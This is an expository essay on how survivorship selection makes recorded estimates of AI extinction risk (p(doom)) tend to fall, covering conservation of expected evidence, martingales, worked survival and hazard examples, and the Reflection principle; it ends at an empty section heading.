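# Why recorded estimates of extinction risk can fall among survivors: credences, survival and p(doom)

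## Credences about extinction and why they should have no predictable direction

Many researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity, and they revise their estimates as the technology changes. Nobody will write down an estimate after human extinction, so every series of estimates that anyone can read comes from a history in which forecasters survived. Because of this selection, recorded estimates can tend to fall over the years even when each forecaster reasoned correctly at each date.

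Suppose a forecaster says in 2026 that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and ten years later she says 10%. The first estimate may have been wrong, or the second may be biased because ten years without disaster have made her complacent. It is also possible that each estimate was right given what she knew at the time. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how a rational person's estimates can change, and the standard answer is a short theorem about averages.

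### Credence, p(doom) and evidence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0% (certain that the claim is false) to 100% (certain that it is true). A credence need not rest on a measured frequency, so people can have credences about human extinction even though it has never happened.

A person's p(doom) is their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it a subjective probability and says that there is no standard way to calculate it, and that each figure reflects one person's judgment of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to align with human aims, and how well governments will cope. People also disagree about which outcomes count as doom. Here, unless otherwise noted, p(doom) covers only catastrophes that leave no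 forecaster alive.

Evidence moves credences through conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

A forecaster who learns only E should update by Bayes' rule, adopting P(H | E) as her new credence in H.

Suppose a method for keeping advanced AI under human control is in a trial whose result is due in two years. The forecaster at 20% thinks the method has an 80% chance of passing. Her 20% for extinction consists of a 12% chance that the method passes and extinction comes later anyway, and an 8% chance that it fails and extinction comes later. Her credence in extinction should fall to 12/80, or 15%, if she learns that the method passed, and rise to 8/20, or 40%, if she learns that it failed.

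### Conservation of expected evidence

She can work out in advance what her credence will be on average once the result is in. It will be 15% with probability 0.8 and 40% with probability 0.2. The average is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 12% + 8% = 20%, which is the credence she started with.

No choice of numbers would have given a different result. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the general rule the name in his title: the expected credence after seeing the evidence must equal the credence before. The proof takes two lines. Either E is true or it is false, so the probability of H is the sum of two parts, and the definition of conditional probability rewrites each part as a product:

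P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the average of the two possible later credences, each weighted by the chance of ending up with it. If the evidence has more than two possible results, the sum has one such term for each result.

Yudkowsky illustrates a breach of the rule with the *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631, in which the priest Friedrich Spee described how courts condemned accused witches. The courts treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. A judge who reasons this way expects to become more confident whatever he finds, so he has no reason to hold a lower credence before he asks.

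The mathematics is much older than Yudkowsky's name for it. LessWrong's *conservation of expected evidence* notes that probability theorists call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites a statistical paper by Goldstein from 1983 and a philosophical one by Skyrms from 1997. Readers of the blog had been asked what they should expect to believe about an unknown chance after two more observations. The right answer was what they already believed, and most of the Bayesians who replied got it wrong. The word "expected" may be part of the trouble, because an expected value is an average and need not be close to any of the possible values. The forecaster waiting for the trial has an expected credence of 20%, but she is certain that in two years her credence will be either 15% or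 40%.

### Martingales: what the rule forbids and allows

A forecaster usually updates many times, and the rule applies at every step. Mathematicians call the resulting pattern a martingale: a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals the present value. If X<sub>t</sub> is the credence at time t and F<sub>t</sub> stands for the information available then, the condition is

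E[X<sub>t+1</sub> | F<sub>t</sub>] = X<sub>t</sub>

In *Martingales and risk neutral probability*, lecture slides for an MIT course, Sheffield gives the example of Ivan, who opens an email from his girlfriend with the subject line "some possibly serious news". He puts the chance that she will break up with him by the end of the email at 20%. As he reads, his estimate drops to 12%, climbs to 52% when a man named Robert is mentioned, and reaches zero at the last line. These swings are not irrational, because the martingale condition rules out only expected changes. If Ivan had thought, when his estimate was 20%, that it would average 30% after the next line, it should already have been 30%.

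The condition requires the expected change in a credence to be zero, but it allows the direction of the change to be predictable. The forecaster above is 80% sure that her credence will fall, yet she has no reason to lower it now, because the likely fall is 5 points and the unlikely rise is 20, and 0.8 × 5 equals 0.2 × 20. Writers on the subject sometimes miss this. *Martingale Score* (2025), which turns the rule into a test of how language models reason, is right about the expected change, but it wrongly infers that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a Bayesian's next update from the prior alone.

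The no-drift rule still limits how likely a forecaster can think a large rise is. If her credence is now 1%, she cannot consistently think it more than 10% likely that it will be 10% or higher on some later date. Those futures alone would add more than one percentage point to her average future credence, and no other future could lower that average to 1%, since a credence cannot be negative. Carlsmith draws this consequence in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a modern statement of the rule.

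Neither the fall from 20% to 10% nor a long run of small changes in the same direction breaks a rule by itself. The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* disputes the complaint that a person whose credence in AI risk rises steadily should have noticed the trend and jumped to the end of it. A good forecaster's credence can move steadily in one direction if each step was the likelier and smaller of the possible moves. There is reason for suspicion if she could have predicted beforehand that the average move would be downward.

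A forecaster can pass this test and still be inaccurate. Sheffield stresses that the martingale property holds relative to the forecaster's own probabilities, however poorly informed those are, so someone with absurd opinions about AI can still update them correctly. Real people only approximate this ideal. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves the same result for a patient's estimated risk as test results come in, but treats the property as an idealization from which estimates in practice depart. If a forecaster's number drifts, careless updating is therefore always one possible explanation, and extinction is another.

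### The outcomes in which nobody holds a credence

The average in the proof is taken over every outcome. If someone averages over only a selection of outcomes, credences can drift in one direction even when nobody has made an error. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, from Bayesian Spectacles, works through an example with two rival hypotheses that start at 50% each. The data raise the first hypothesis's credence to 60% on average when it is true and lower it to 40% on average when it is false, so the overall average stays at 50%. But an observer who looked only at cases where the first hypothesis is true would see its credence rise by ten points on average. The same selection applies to the claim in *What's BLUF?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a forecaster who starts at 60% on some event will on average revise towards 100%. That is correct for the histories in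 which the event happens, but in the others she revises towards zero.

Most subjects involve no such selection. Ivan will read the last line of his email whether the news is good or bad, and a voter who follows an election forecast will still be alive to learn who won. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022), a set of lecture notes for graduate students, presents the textbook model, which assumes that in every possible state of the world the agent is informed of a set of states containing the actual one. That assumption fails in any state where the agent is dead. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) separates these cases explicitly in a blog post on how to score a believer who may die at the next moment, dividing the possibilities into D for death and L for life.

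The theorem still holds. The conditional probability of extinction, given that extinction has happened, is 100% whether or not anyone is alive to believe it. The forecaster in 2026 can include that figure in her calculation, and her expected later value is then still 20%. This result does not carry over to the written record, which has no entry for the branch where AI has killed everyone by 2036.

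The missing entry is 100%, the highest possible. If the average across all branches is 20%, the remaining branches must average less than 20%. The forecaster could therefore have known in 2026 that, if she survived, her credence in 2036 would on average be lower. That gave her no reason to lower it in 2026, because the fatal branch was still possible. Carlsmith's essay excludes this complication with the words "anthropic effects aside", where "anthropic" is the usual term for effects that depend on whether observers exist.

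The gap appears only if the event kills everyone who could have recorded the outcome. When one person dies, their own series of forecasts ends early, but others can still record what happened. A doctor who forecasts that a patient will die can outlive the patient and note the outcome, and if the doctor dies too, a colleague can complete the file.

### Catastrophes that leave a record

Not every existential catastrophe does this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that discussions of AI risk often run together:

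- human extinction, in which every living member of the species has disappeared;
- irreversible collapse, in which people may remain alive but have lost for good the capacity to restore a viable civilization;
- permanent disempowerment, in which humanity has lost all meaningful influence over its long-term course, possibly while living in material comfort.

After extinction, nobody would be left to record it or update a forecast. After permanent disempowerment, people could still record what had happened, and a forecaster who once put its probability at 20% could raise her figure to 100%, though perhaps late or amid disagreement. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that the loss of influence could build up gradually through delegation and dependence, without an acute disaster to mark its date. Entries in the record would then be disputed rather than missing. After a collapse, the survivors would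 know that something terrible had happened, but they might be unable to keep or find the old forecasts.

The record also depends on how quickly extinction happens. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish completed extinction from a state in which humans are still alive but can no longer reproduce. People in that state could record credences near 100% for decades, so a slow extinction would appear in the record as a steep rise that people could read until the last of them died. A sudden extinction might leave only the low credences recorded before it.

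Published estimates often combine extinction with outcomes that leave survivors. According to a later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the mean estimate on the forecasting platform Metaculus for human extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with about three of the five points due to AI. An almost-extinction leaves survivors, who could in principle settle the question. The same paper presents Toby Ord's figure of one in six as a probability of extinction, although Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), gave it for existential catastrophe in general, which includes outcomes that people live through. If a forecaster's 20% estimate consists of 8 points for extinction and 12 for permanent disempowerment, only the 8 points refer to an outcome that nobody could record.

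## How missing extinction entries make the recorded average fall

The size of the expected fall depends on two numbers. One is the forecaster's present credence, p, that extinction will happen before a fixed deadline. The other is the hazard, q, the probability that extinction will happen in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. A period can be any length, but a year is convenient. Since the coming year lies before the deadline, q cannot exceed p.

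### The expected fall over one year

With probability q, humanity is extinct a year from now. The correct credence is then 100%, though nobody holds it. With probability 1 − q people are still alive, and the forecaster's new credence depends on what she has learned during the year. Let m stand for the average of the credences she might then hold, weighted by their probabilities. The no-drift rule covers both outcomes together, so

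p = q × 1 + (1 − q) × m

and therefore

m = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Subtracting p gives the expected change in the survivors' record:

m − p = −q(1 − p) / (1 − q)

For a forecaster whose p(doom) is 20% and who puts the coming year's hazard at 2%, m is 18/98, or about 18.4%. If she survives to make another entry, she should expect it to be about 1.6 points lower. When the hazard is small, the fall is roughly the hazard multiplied by the credence in safety, here 2% × 80%.

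The change is never positive, and it is zero only if the coming year carries no danger or p is already 100%. A person who believes that every future year carries the same 1% danger, without end, is certain that extinction will come eventually, so her p is 100% and stays there however many safe years pass. If the whole danger lies in the coming year, q equals p and every survivor's credence drops to zero.

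The formula determines the survivors' average estimate, but not how each survivor reaches a new one. Part of the danger may have passed, a safe year may suggest that the hazard was lower than people feared, or there may have been news. If one survivor in ten hears something alarming and moves from 20% to 50%, the other nine must average about 14.9%, because 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 14.9% comes to about 18.4%.

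Both credences must refer to the same claim. A question about "the next ten years" asked each January covers a different period every time, so the answer can change for that reason alone.

### Many years, and the formula in reverse

Written in terms of safety, the result is simpler. The survivors' average credence that extinction will not come is 1 − m, and it equals (1 − p)/(1 − q). Living through a year therefore divides the credence in safety by the chance of living through it. The same holds for any number of years. Let S be the chance, judged at the start, of surviving all of them. Then

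m = 1 − (1 − p) / S

If the forecaster knows each year's hazard in advance, S is the product of the yearly chances of survival. At 2% a year, S is 90.4% over five years and 81.7% over ten, so an initial extinction estimate of 20% falls to 11.5% and then to 2.1%. After eleven years it is about 0.1%. Nobody can consistently put the total danger at 20% and also expect a 2% hazard for twelve years in a row, because those twelve years alone would carry a 21.5% chance of extinction.

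Someone who reads an old record has the two credences and wants to know what could have produced the difference. If a is the earlier figure and b the later one, solving for the chance of extinction in between gives

1 − S = (a − b) / (1 − b)

If survival alone explains the fall, the forecaster must have started with this probability of extinction during the interval.

| Recorded fall | Chance of extinction during the interval needed to explain it |
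|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 50% |
| 50% to 40% | 16.7% |
| 50% to 20% | 37.5% |
| 20% to 10% | 11.1% |
| 10% to 5% | 5.3% |
| 5% to 4% | 1.0% |

For survival to lower an estimate of extinction risk by ten points, the share of histories that must have ended depends on the starting estimate. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the credence in safety, from 10% to 20%, which survival can do only if half of all histories have ended. A fall from 20% to 10% raises the credence in safety by an eighth, from 80% to 90%, and the loss of one history in nine is enough.

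The forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 20% in 2026 to 10% in 2036. Survival explains the whole change only if in 2026 she put the chance of extinction by 2036 at 11.1%, more than half of her total. Some people do expect the danger to come that early. But if she had spread her 20% evenly over the 74 years to 2100, the first ten years would have accounted for only 2.7 percentage points, and surviving them would have lowered her estimate to 17.8%. The other 7.8 points would need a different cause, such as good news about AI safety, a change in her method or a mistake.

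### A falling total and a growing yearly danger

A forecaster's p(doom) can fall even while the danger in each coming year rises. An example comes from *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, a forum thread begun by Thomas Kwa, who had argued that a well-informed person's p(doom) should move by a percentage point in many weeks. Lawrence Chan answered with an extreme case in which it hardly moves from week to week. A forecaster puts p(doom) at 50%, spreads it evenly over the next ten years, and believes that there is no danger afterwards. Her only evidence is whether the world has ended.

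Chan divided 50 points by 520 weeks and got a typical weekly change of about 0.1 points. He added that she should expect an average of only 0.5 weeks with a change of more than one point, because such a change happens only if doom arrives, which has a probability of one half. If everyone dies, nobody records that large change, so survivors see only a long series of tiny reductions.

Counting cases gives her exact credence. Her beliefs amount to twenty equally likely possibilities: ten in which extinction comes, one for each of years one to ten, and ten in which it never comes. Each safe year rules out one of the extinction possibilities. After five safe years, fifteen possibilities remain and five of them end in extinction, so her credence in extinction is 5/15, or 33%. The probability of extinction in the next year is 1/15, or 6.7%, up from 1/20, or 5%, at the start.

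| Safe years so far | Credence in extinction by the end of year ten | Hazard in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| 7 | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

At the start of year ten her total is down to 9.1%, less than a fifth of its starting value, while the yearly hazard has nearly doubled. All the remaining danger lies in the next twelve months, so the total equals the hazard for that year. The total also falls faster over time, from about 0.05 points a week at the beginning to 0.19 at the end, so Chan's 0.1 is an average over the whole period. A government that watched only the total would grow less worried every year, even though the last year is the most dangerous.

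*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994), a psychology paper, studies the same arithmetic in harmless settings. In one example, a person searches a desk with eight drawers for a letter that has an 80% chance of being there. With every empty drawer, the chance that the letter is anywhere in the desk goes down and the chance that it is in the next drawer goes up. After seven empty drawers, both chances are one third. Another example is a geneticist who was told that his dean might telephone between ten and eleven. By half past ten he was rightly losing confidence that the call would come, and rightly more nervous about putting another batch of flies to sleep, since a call in the next few minutes would ruin the inspection.

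Another of their examples more closely resembles extinction. In a novel by Graham Greene, the rich Dr Fischer offers six guests a barrel of six Christmas crackers. Five hold large cheques, and the sixth may hold a bomb that will kill whoever pulls it. If the guests initially think there is a 1/2 chance of a bomb, that chance falls to 5/11 after one harmless cracker and to 1/7 after five. Meanwhile, the chance that the next cracker explodes rises from 1/12 before the first pull to 1/7 before the last. Mrs Montgomery pushes forward to go first because the odds will never be so good again. If she survives, the next guest will indeed face a larger risk. But she gains nothing by hurrying, because before the game starts every place in the queue carries the same 1/12 risk. Later guests pull a more dangerous cracker if their turn comes, but they might never have to pull one, because the bomb may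 have gone off already.

Few people see that the total chance falls while the next-step chance rises. Falk and her colleagues gave desk and bus-stop versions of the problem to 61 students in Massachusetts. 35 students said the total falls and 27 said the next-step chance rises, but only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. The most common mistakes were to hold one of the two figures constant. In Chan's case, a person who holds the total constant stays at 50% through nine safe years. A person who holds the yearly chance at 5% subtracts five points after each safe year and reaches 25% after five years, when the correct figure is 33%.

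The researchers then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked to represent the possibility that the search would fail. A third of a new group solved that version, but none of them could apply the method to waiting for a bus, which has the same structure. Waiting for a catastrophe also has this structure.

The hazard rises because the risk is spread evenly over the years, and it can fall if the risk is spread differently. Suppose that a forecaster puts 25 percentage points of risk on the first year, 12.5 on the second, and half the previous year's amount on each year after that. After one safe year, her hazard falls from 25% to 12.5/75, or 16.7%, and her total falls as well. The total can therefore fall whether the yearly hazard is rising or falling, and the reader can find out which only from the forecast for the coming year.

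### Warnings and the loss of old entries

Chan's forecaster learns only that she has survived. He and Kwa agreed that a well-informed person is almost never in that position, since evidence about AI arrives all the time. One commenter in the thread expected most long-range forecasts to fall slowly as the deadline approaches, with fairly large jumps upwards whenever something makes the event more likely. Extinction can also bias the record by removing more of these jumps, because people are more often warned in the worlds that end than in those that survive.

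This example uses 1,000 equally likely possible worlds as a counting device, and it works whether or not other worlds exist. AI will eventually cause extinction in 200 of them, so everyone initially estimates the risk at 20%. A test then produces a warning in some worlds but not in others.

| Result | Worlds | Doomed | Surviving | Credence after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
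| No warning | 700 | 50 | 650 | 7.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% on average |

On the day of the result, all 1,000 worlds contain forecasters, and their average credence is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 7.1% = 20%, as the no-drift rule requires. Later, 200 of the worlds end. Historians in the remaining 800 look up what forecasters wrote on that day. They find 50% in 150 worlds and 7.1% in 650, an average of 15.2%. The average in the survivors' archives therefore falls from 20% to 15.2% on the day of the result, before anyone has died.

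The fall in Chan's case has a different cause. Every world that reaches year five in that case has the same file, with estimates falling from 50% to 33%, so losing some worlds in year six doesn't change the earlier entries of the others. With warnings, the files differ, and extinction removes a larger share of those with high estimates. Half the worlds with a warning disappear, compared with one in fourteen of the rest.

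The amount of this selection depends on when someone reads the archive. A historian who read the files the day after the test would find no bias, because all 1,000 worlds would still have historians. Today's archives are missing only the histories that have already ended.

The general rule comes from Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*. They describe Alice, who updates on a signal without knowing the truth, and Carroll, who knows the truth and predicts what Alice will come to believe. Carroll should expect her to move towards it. The survivor who reads old forecasts is in Carroll's position, since she knows that extinction did not come and the forecasters did not. In terms of p(doom), the result is that the share of histories in which forecasters held credence c is multiplied, among survivors, by

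(1 − c) / (1 − p)

Of the histories in which a forecaster correctly holds credence c, a fraction 1 − c survive, compared with 1 − p of all histories. In the example, counting only survivors multiplies the share of histories with a warning by 0.5/0.8, which reduces it from 30% to 18.75%. The share without a warning is multiplied by 0.929/0.8 and grows from 70% to 81.25%.

Because the multiplier shrinks steadily as c grows, the bias remains even among credences within a chosen range, as Hart and Rinott prove. If an archivist discards every figure below 5% or above 60%, the average of the remaining figures among survivors will still be no higher than their average across all histories, and will usually be lower.

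Hart and Rinott were surprised that such a simple result seemed to be unknown. The weaker claim about averages had appeared before, for instance in Francetich and Kreps's *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (2014), but none of the colleagues they asked had heard of it. The forum post *Expect to know better when you know more* gives its own proof, and its author reports searching for two hours without finding an earlier one. A companion paper with nearly the same title, *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), extends the claim to a series of observations and shows that each further observation raises the average credence in whatever is true. For survivors, it is true that extinction does not happen, so their average p(doom) falls with every informative result, not just from beginning to end.

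All of this assumes the reader knows only that people survived. Hart and Rinott warn that knowing more can reverse the direction, and they construct an example with three equally likely states. They don't label the states, but the first can stand for extinction, the second for a world that was never in much danger and the third for a narrow escape. A test gives a reassuring result with probability 3/8 in the first state, 3/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. p(doom) starts at 33.3%, then falls to 23.1% after a reassuring result or rises to 45.5% after an alarming one.

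Among all survivors, the recorded average after the test is 31.5%, which is lower than the starting figure, as expected. Among worlds that narrowly escaped, it is 34.3%, which is higher than the starting figure, because these worlds produced alarming results more often than the average world did. A historian who knows that her world came close to disaster should therefore not assume that selection lowered the old estimates.

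### The fall depends on how much credences vary

The multiplier leads to a compact formula for the size of the bias. Multiply each possible credence c by its new share among survivors and add up the results. The total is p minus the average of c², divided by 1 − p. The average of c² is p² plus the variance of c, where the variance is the average squared distance from p. So

average among survivors = p − (variance of c) / (1 − p)

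In the 1,000 worlds, the credence ends up 30 points above 20% with probability 0.3 and 12.9 points below it with probability 0.7, so its variance is 0.0386. Dividing by 0.8 gives 0.048, or 4.8 points, the same fall found by counting archives.

If a test gives forecasters no information, their credences don't change, so the variance is zero and the survivors' recorded average does not fall. The more the evidence separates doomed worlds from safe ones, the larger the bias in the archives. With perfect evidence, the credence goes to 100% in the doomed worlds and to zero in the safe ones. Its variance is then p(1 − p), and dividing by 1 − p gives a fall of p. The survivors' average is therefore zero, which is correct because they had all learned that they were safe.

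Kwa's argument in the thread relies on the same quantity. He imagines a p(doom) that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time, with equal chances, until it hits 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.0001 to the variance, and the total must average 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. The average is 1,600 steps from 20% and 99 from 1%, though half of the paths from 1% end at the first step. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, 2,500 steps come to four or five a week.

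The surviving histories are those that end at 0%, and the multiplier shows how they differ from the rest. Suppose the credence now stands at p and the next step has size d. A history that moves up to p + d has a chance of 1 − p − d of surviving in the end, while one that moves down to p − d has a chance of 1 − p + d. Among eventual survivors the two moves are therefore no longer equally likely:

chance of a step up = ½ × (1 − p − d) / (1 − p)

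chance of a step down = ½ × (1 − p + d) / (1 − p)

If the estimated risk is 50% and moves in steps of one percentage point, survivors have a 49% chance of seeing it rise and a 51% chance of seeing it fall. The average change is −d²/(1 − p), where p is the current estimate and d is the step size, so at 50% the average fall is 0.02 points. At 90%, the chances are 45% and 55%, and the average fall is 0.1 points. At 99%, survivors can only see the estimate fall, because a rise to 100% would mean certain extinction.

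At Kwa's rate of 2,500 steps in ten years, a survivor whose estimate is 50% should expect it to fall by 0.1 percentage points a week, which is also the average fall in Chan's model. The averages match because both models start at 50% and end at zero after about ten years. Single records look very different, since the estimate falls every week in Chan's model but is almost as likely to rise as to fall at each step in Kwa's.

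### Credences that change continuously

If the steps become smaller and more frequent, the credence turns into what mathematicians call a diffusion, a quantity that moves continuously and at random. Its equation is

dp = σ dW

Here dp is the change in the credence p over a very short time, and dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance equal to the length of that time. The volatility σ sets how strongly the credence responds to the shock, so σ² is the variance the credence gains per unit of time. The volatility can depend on the date and on the current value of p. The process is called driftless because the equation has no term that pushes the credence steadily in either direction. Once the credence reaches 0 or 1, it stays there, because the forecaster then knows the answer, or would if she were alive. This is called absorption.

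Now keep only the histories that end at 0. Within them the credence acquires a drift, an expected change per unit of time, of

−σ² / (1 − p)

The drift has the same formula as for single steps, with σ² in place of d². *Conditioned Martingales* (Perkowski and Ruf, 2012) derives the general version. Conditioning a diffusion on which end it reaches leaves its volatility σ unchanged and adds a drift of σ² × h′/h, where h(p) is proportional to the chance of reaching that end from p, and h′ is its slope. A driftless credence has a 1 − p chance of ending at 0, so a forecaster at 20% has an 80% chance of turning out to be safe. The slope of 1 − p is −1, so the added drift is −σ²/(1 − p).

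The technique goes back to the probabilist Joseph Doob and has uses outside forecasting. *On Maximum Increase and Decrease of Brownian Motion* applies the same h′/h term to a random path that must reach one level before another. In genetics, *Analysis and rejection sampling of Wright-Fisher diffusion bridges* (2013) applies the method to the frequency of a gene variant in a population, which also moves at random between 0 and 1, given its final value. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) points out that economists have a related problem with share prices, since their data come from markets and companies that survived.

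If a credence of 20% typically moves by 5 points in a year, σ² is 0.0025 and the drift among survivors is about 0.3 points a year. If it typically moves by 10 points, the drift is 1.25 points a year. For a credence of 80% with the same 10-point moves, the drift is 5 points a year, because only one in five such histories survives and the survivors are a much more unusual group.

Commenters in the thread raised two objections to this model. One is that beliefs about AI do not move smoothly. News comes in bursts, and commenters asked why p(doom) should move like a particle jittering in water. The continuous formula does require smooth movement, but the formula with the variance holds for one large jump as well as for many small steps, provided the forecaster's credences obey the no-drift rule.

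The other objection, that real people's estimates may swing for reasons other than evidence, is more serious for anyone who wants to apply the formula to recorded estimates. A participant noticed that his p(doom) often moved by 5 points within one to three weeks. He calculated that from 50% he should expect about ten such moves a year if the evidence were spread over a decade, and concluded that he was updating too much. Kwa and Chan write that people's feelings about doom go up and down, but that people leave these swings out of the p(doom) they report. If some of these swings do get into published figures, they add to the variance of a record without adding to the bias, because a forecaster's mood does not affect how often worlds end. Using the raw variance of such estimates in the formula would then overstate how much selection has lowered them.

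The smooth model also assumes that extinction never comes as a surprise. A credence that moves continuously must pass through 60%, 80% and 95% before reaching 100%, so every doomed world in the model gets a long and growing warning, whereas no doomed world gets one in Chan's case. If some extinctions follow warnings and others are sudden, survivors' records contain both kinds of fall. Old, high entries have disappeared along with the worlds that held them, and new entries are lower because dangerous time has passed.

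### One history can still rise

All these formulas describe averages over possible histories, so they do not predict that the record in any particular surviving history will fall. In Kwa's model, 100 steps after starting at 50%, the credence is above 50% in 46% of all histories and in 38% of those that will eventually end at 0%. Selecting these latter histories lowers the average by 2 points, while the ordinary spread of outcomes after 100 steps is about 10 points in either direction.

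Some survivors' records also contain large rises. Under the limit on large increases that Carlsmith draws from the no-drift rule, a credence of 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%, and a credence that moves in small steps has the full 40% chance. Half of the histories that reach 50% end in extinction, so survivors whose credence once reached 50% make up 20% of all histories. Survivors of every kind make up 80%, so one surviving record in four climbs from 20% to at least 50% before it falls to zero, and its forecasters were right to be alarmed at the time.

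A thousand forecasters in the same world have lived through the same dangers and seen largely the same warnings. Averaging their estimates removes some of their individual errors, but their average is still a single draw from the distribution that the formulas describe.

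## What the Reflection principle requires of a forecaster who may die

Using the drift formula, a forecaster can predict today that, if she is alive next year, her p(doom) will on average be lower than it is now. This seems irrational, because if she expects to think the danger is smaller, she should apparently think so already. This objection usually rests on the Reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in his 1984 essay "Belief and the Will".

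### From Reflection to the average

Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, write the principle as

P<sub>now</sub>(X | P<sub>t</sub>(X) = x) = x

P<sub>now</sub> stands for a person's present credences and P<sub>t</sub> for her credences at a later time t. The Reflection principle says that, supposing she will hold credence x in a claim X at time t, her present credence in X should be x. She can treat her later self as an expert because that self will know everything she knows today and perhaps more. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, lists the familiar exceptions, in which her later opinion doesn't deserve this trust because she may have forgotten things, taken drugs or given in to a prejudice. Kierland and colleagues set these cases aside by considering only ideal reasoners, who always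 update by conditional probability and never lose information. The forecaster here is ideal in that sense, except that she can die.

The principle itself contains no average. To get one, list the credences she might hold at time t as x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, multiply each by the chance that she will hold it, and add up:

P<sub>now</sub>(X) = x<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>now</sub>(P<sub>t</sub>(X) = x<sub>1</sub>) + … + x<sub>n</sub> × P<sub>now</sub>(P<sub>t</sub>(X) = x<sub>n</sub>)

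Each term applies Reflection once. But the sum equals her present credence only if she is certain to hold one of the credences on the list. If she may be dead by then, the sum needs one more term to cover the outcomes in which she holds no credence.

Suppose that her p(doom) is 20%, that the coming year's hazard is 2%, and that one survivor in ten will hear alarming news and move to 50%. In 1,000 equally likely histories, the numbers are:

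| Her credence in a year's time | Histories | Of these, extinct before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 49 |
| 14.9% | 882 | 131 |
| None, because extinction has come | 20 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 |

Reflection holds in both rows where she has a credence. Half of the histories in which she will hold 50% end in extinction, as do 14.9% of those in which she will hold 14.9%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two credences add up to 180/1,000, or 18%, which is p − q, her present credence less the hazard. This is slightly below the survivors' average of 18.4% because it divides the 180 doomed histories by all 1,000, whereas the average divides them by the 980 in which she survives.

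So a forecaster who may die can keep van Fraassen's principle, but she has to give up the rule that her present credence equals her expected future credence. That rule applies only if her possible future credences cover every outcome, and hers leave out 20 histories, all of them doomed. The omission doesn't change the sum for safety, because the missing entries would all have been 0%, and 98% × 81.6% still gives 80%, her credence in safety today.

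### General Reflection and the missing morning

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) proposed a looser rule called General Reflection, which says that a person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have about it at a given later time. This rule does not need exact numbers, so it also covers people whose opinions are vague. Philosophers now call the 1984 principle Special Reflection.

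Van Fraassen argues for the Reflection principle with a weather forecaster named Piero, who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight for the morning news. Someone studies Piero's data and manual and finds that all possible overnight readings would bring the figure below 20%. Piero's method is defective. A listener who has to decide in the evening whether to take an umbrella wants the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and 50% cannot be that estimate under Piero's own procedures.

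Suppose the p(doom) forecaster will learn nothing over the next year except that humanity has survived, if it has. The only credence she can hold next January is 18.4%, so her present 20% lies outside the range of her possible future credences and breaks General Reflection. But she does not share Piero's defect. If his morning figures are sound, his evening figure was too high, because every evening is followed by a morning and it therefore rains on fewer than 20% of the days in question. The forecaster's figures are both right, since 200 of her 1,000 histories end in extinction, as do 180 of the 980 that reach next January.

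Van Fraassen also gives a version of the principle for people who hold beliefs without degrees. Piero's father, Pierone, believes that one of several possibilities is true and rules some of them out as evidence comes in. If he is certain to rule out a particular possibility within a few steps, whatever the evidence, and that possibility is the true one, he will go from a true belief to a false one. Van Fraassen calls this a design flaw. The forecaster does not have this flaw, although she may seem to, because she believes today that extinction may come this year and will certainly have ruled that out if she is alive in January. If extinction does come this year, her true belief will not turn into a false one, because nobody will be alive to believe wrongly that the year was safe.

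Van Fraassen also defended the principle in cases of forgetting and drugs by arguing that the person's "epistemic self" ceases to exist, so the principle does not apply to her. Spohn finds this defence strange, but in extinction the epistemic self literally ceases to exist. The defence protects Special Reflection, which concerns only credences that somebody holds. It does not restore the average, because histories without an epistemic self keep their share of the probability.

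Spohn proposes a second rule for people whose later state is worse than their earlier one. Someone who has forgotten something, for example, should defer to what she used to believe. This rule doesn't justify a survivor's going back to 20%, because she has forgotten nothing, even though the fatal histories are missing from her record. She has learned that the year was safe, and 18.4% is her old opinion updated on that fact.

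### An outside recorder, or a rule for survivors only

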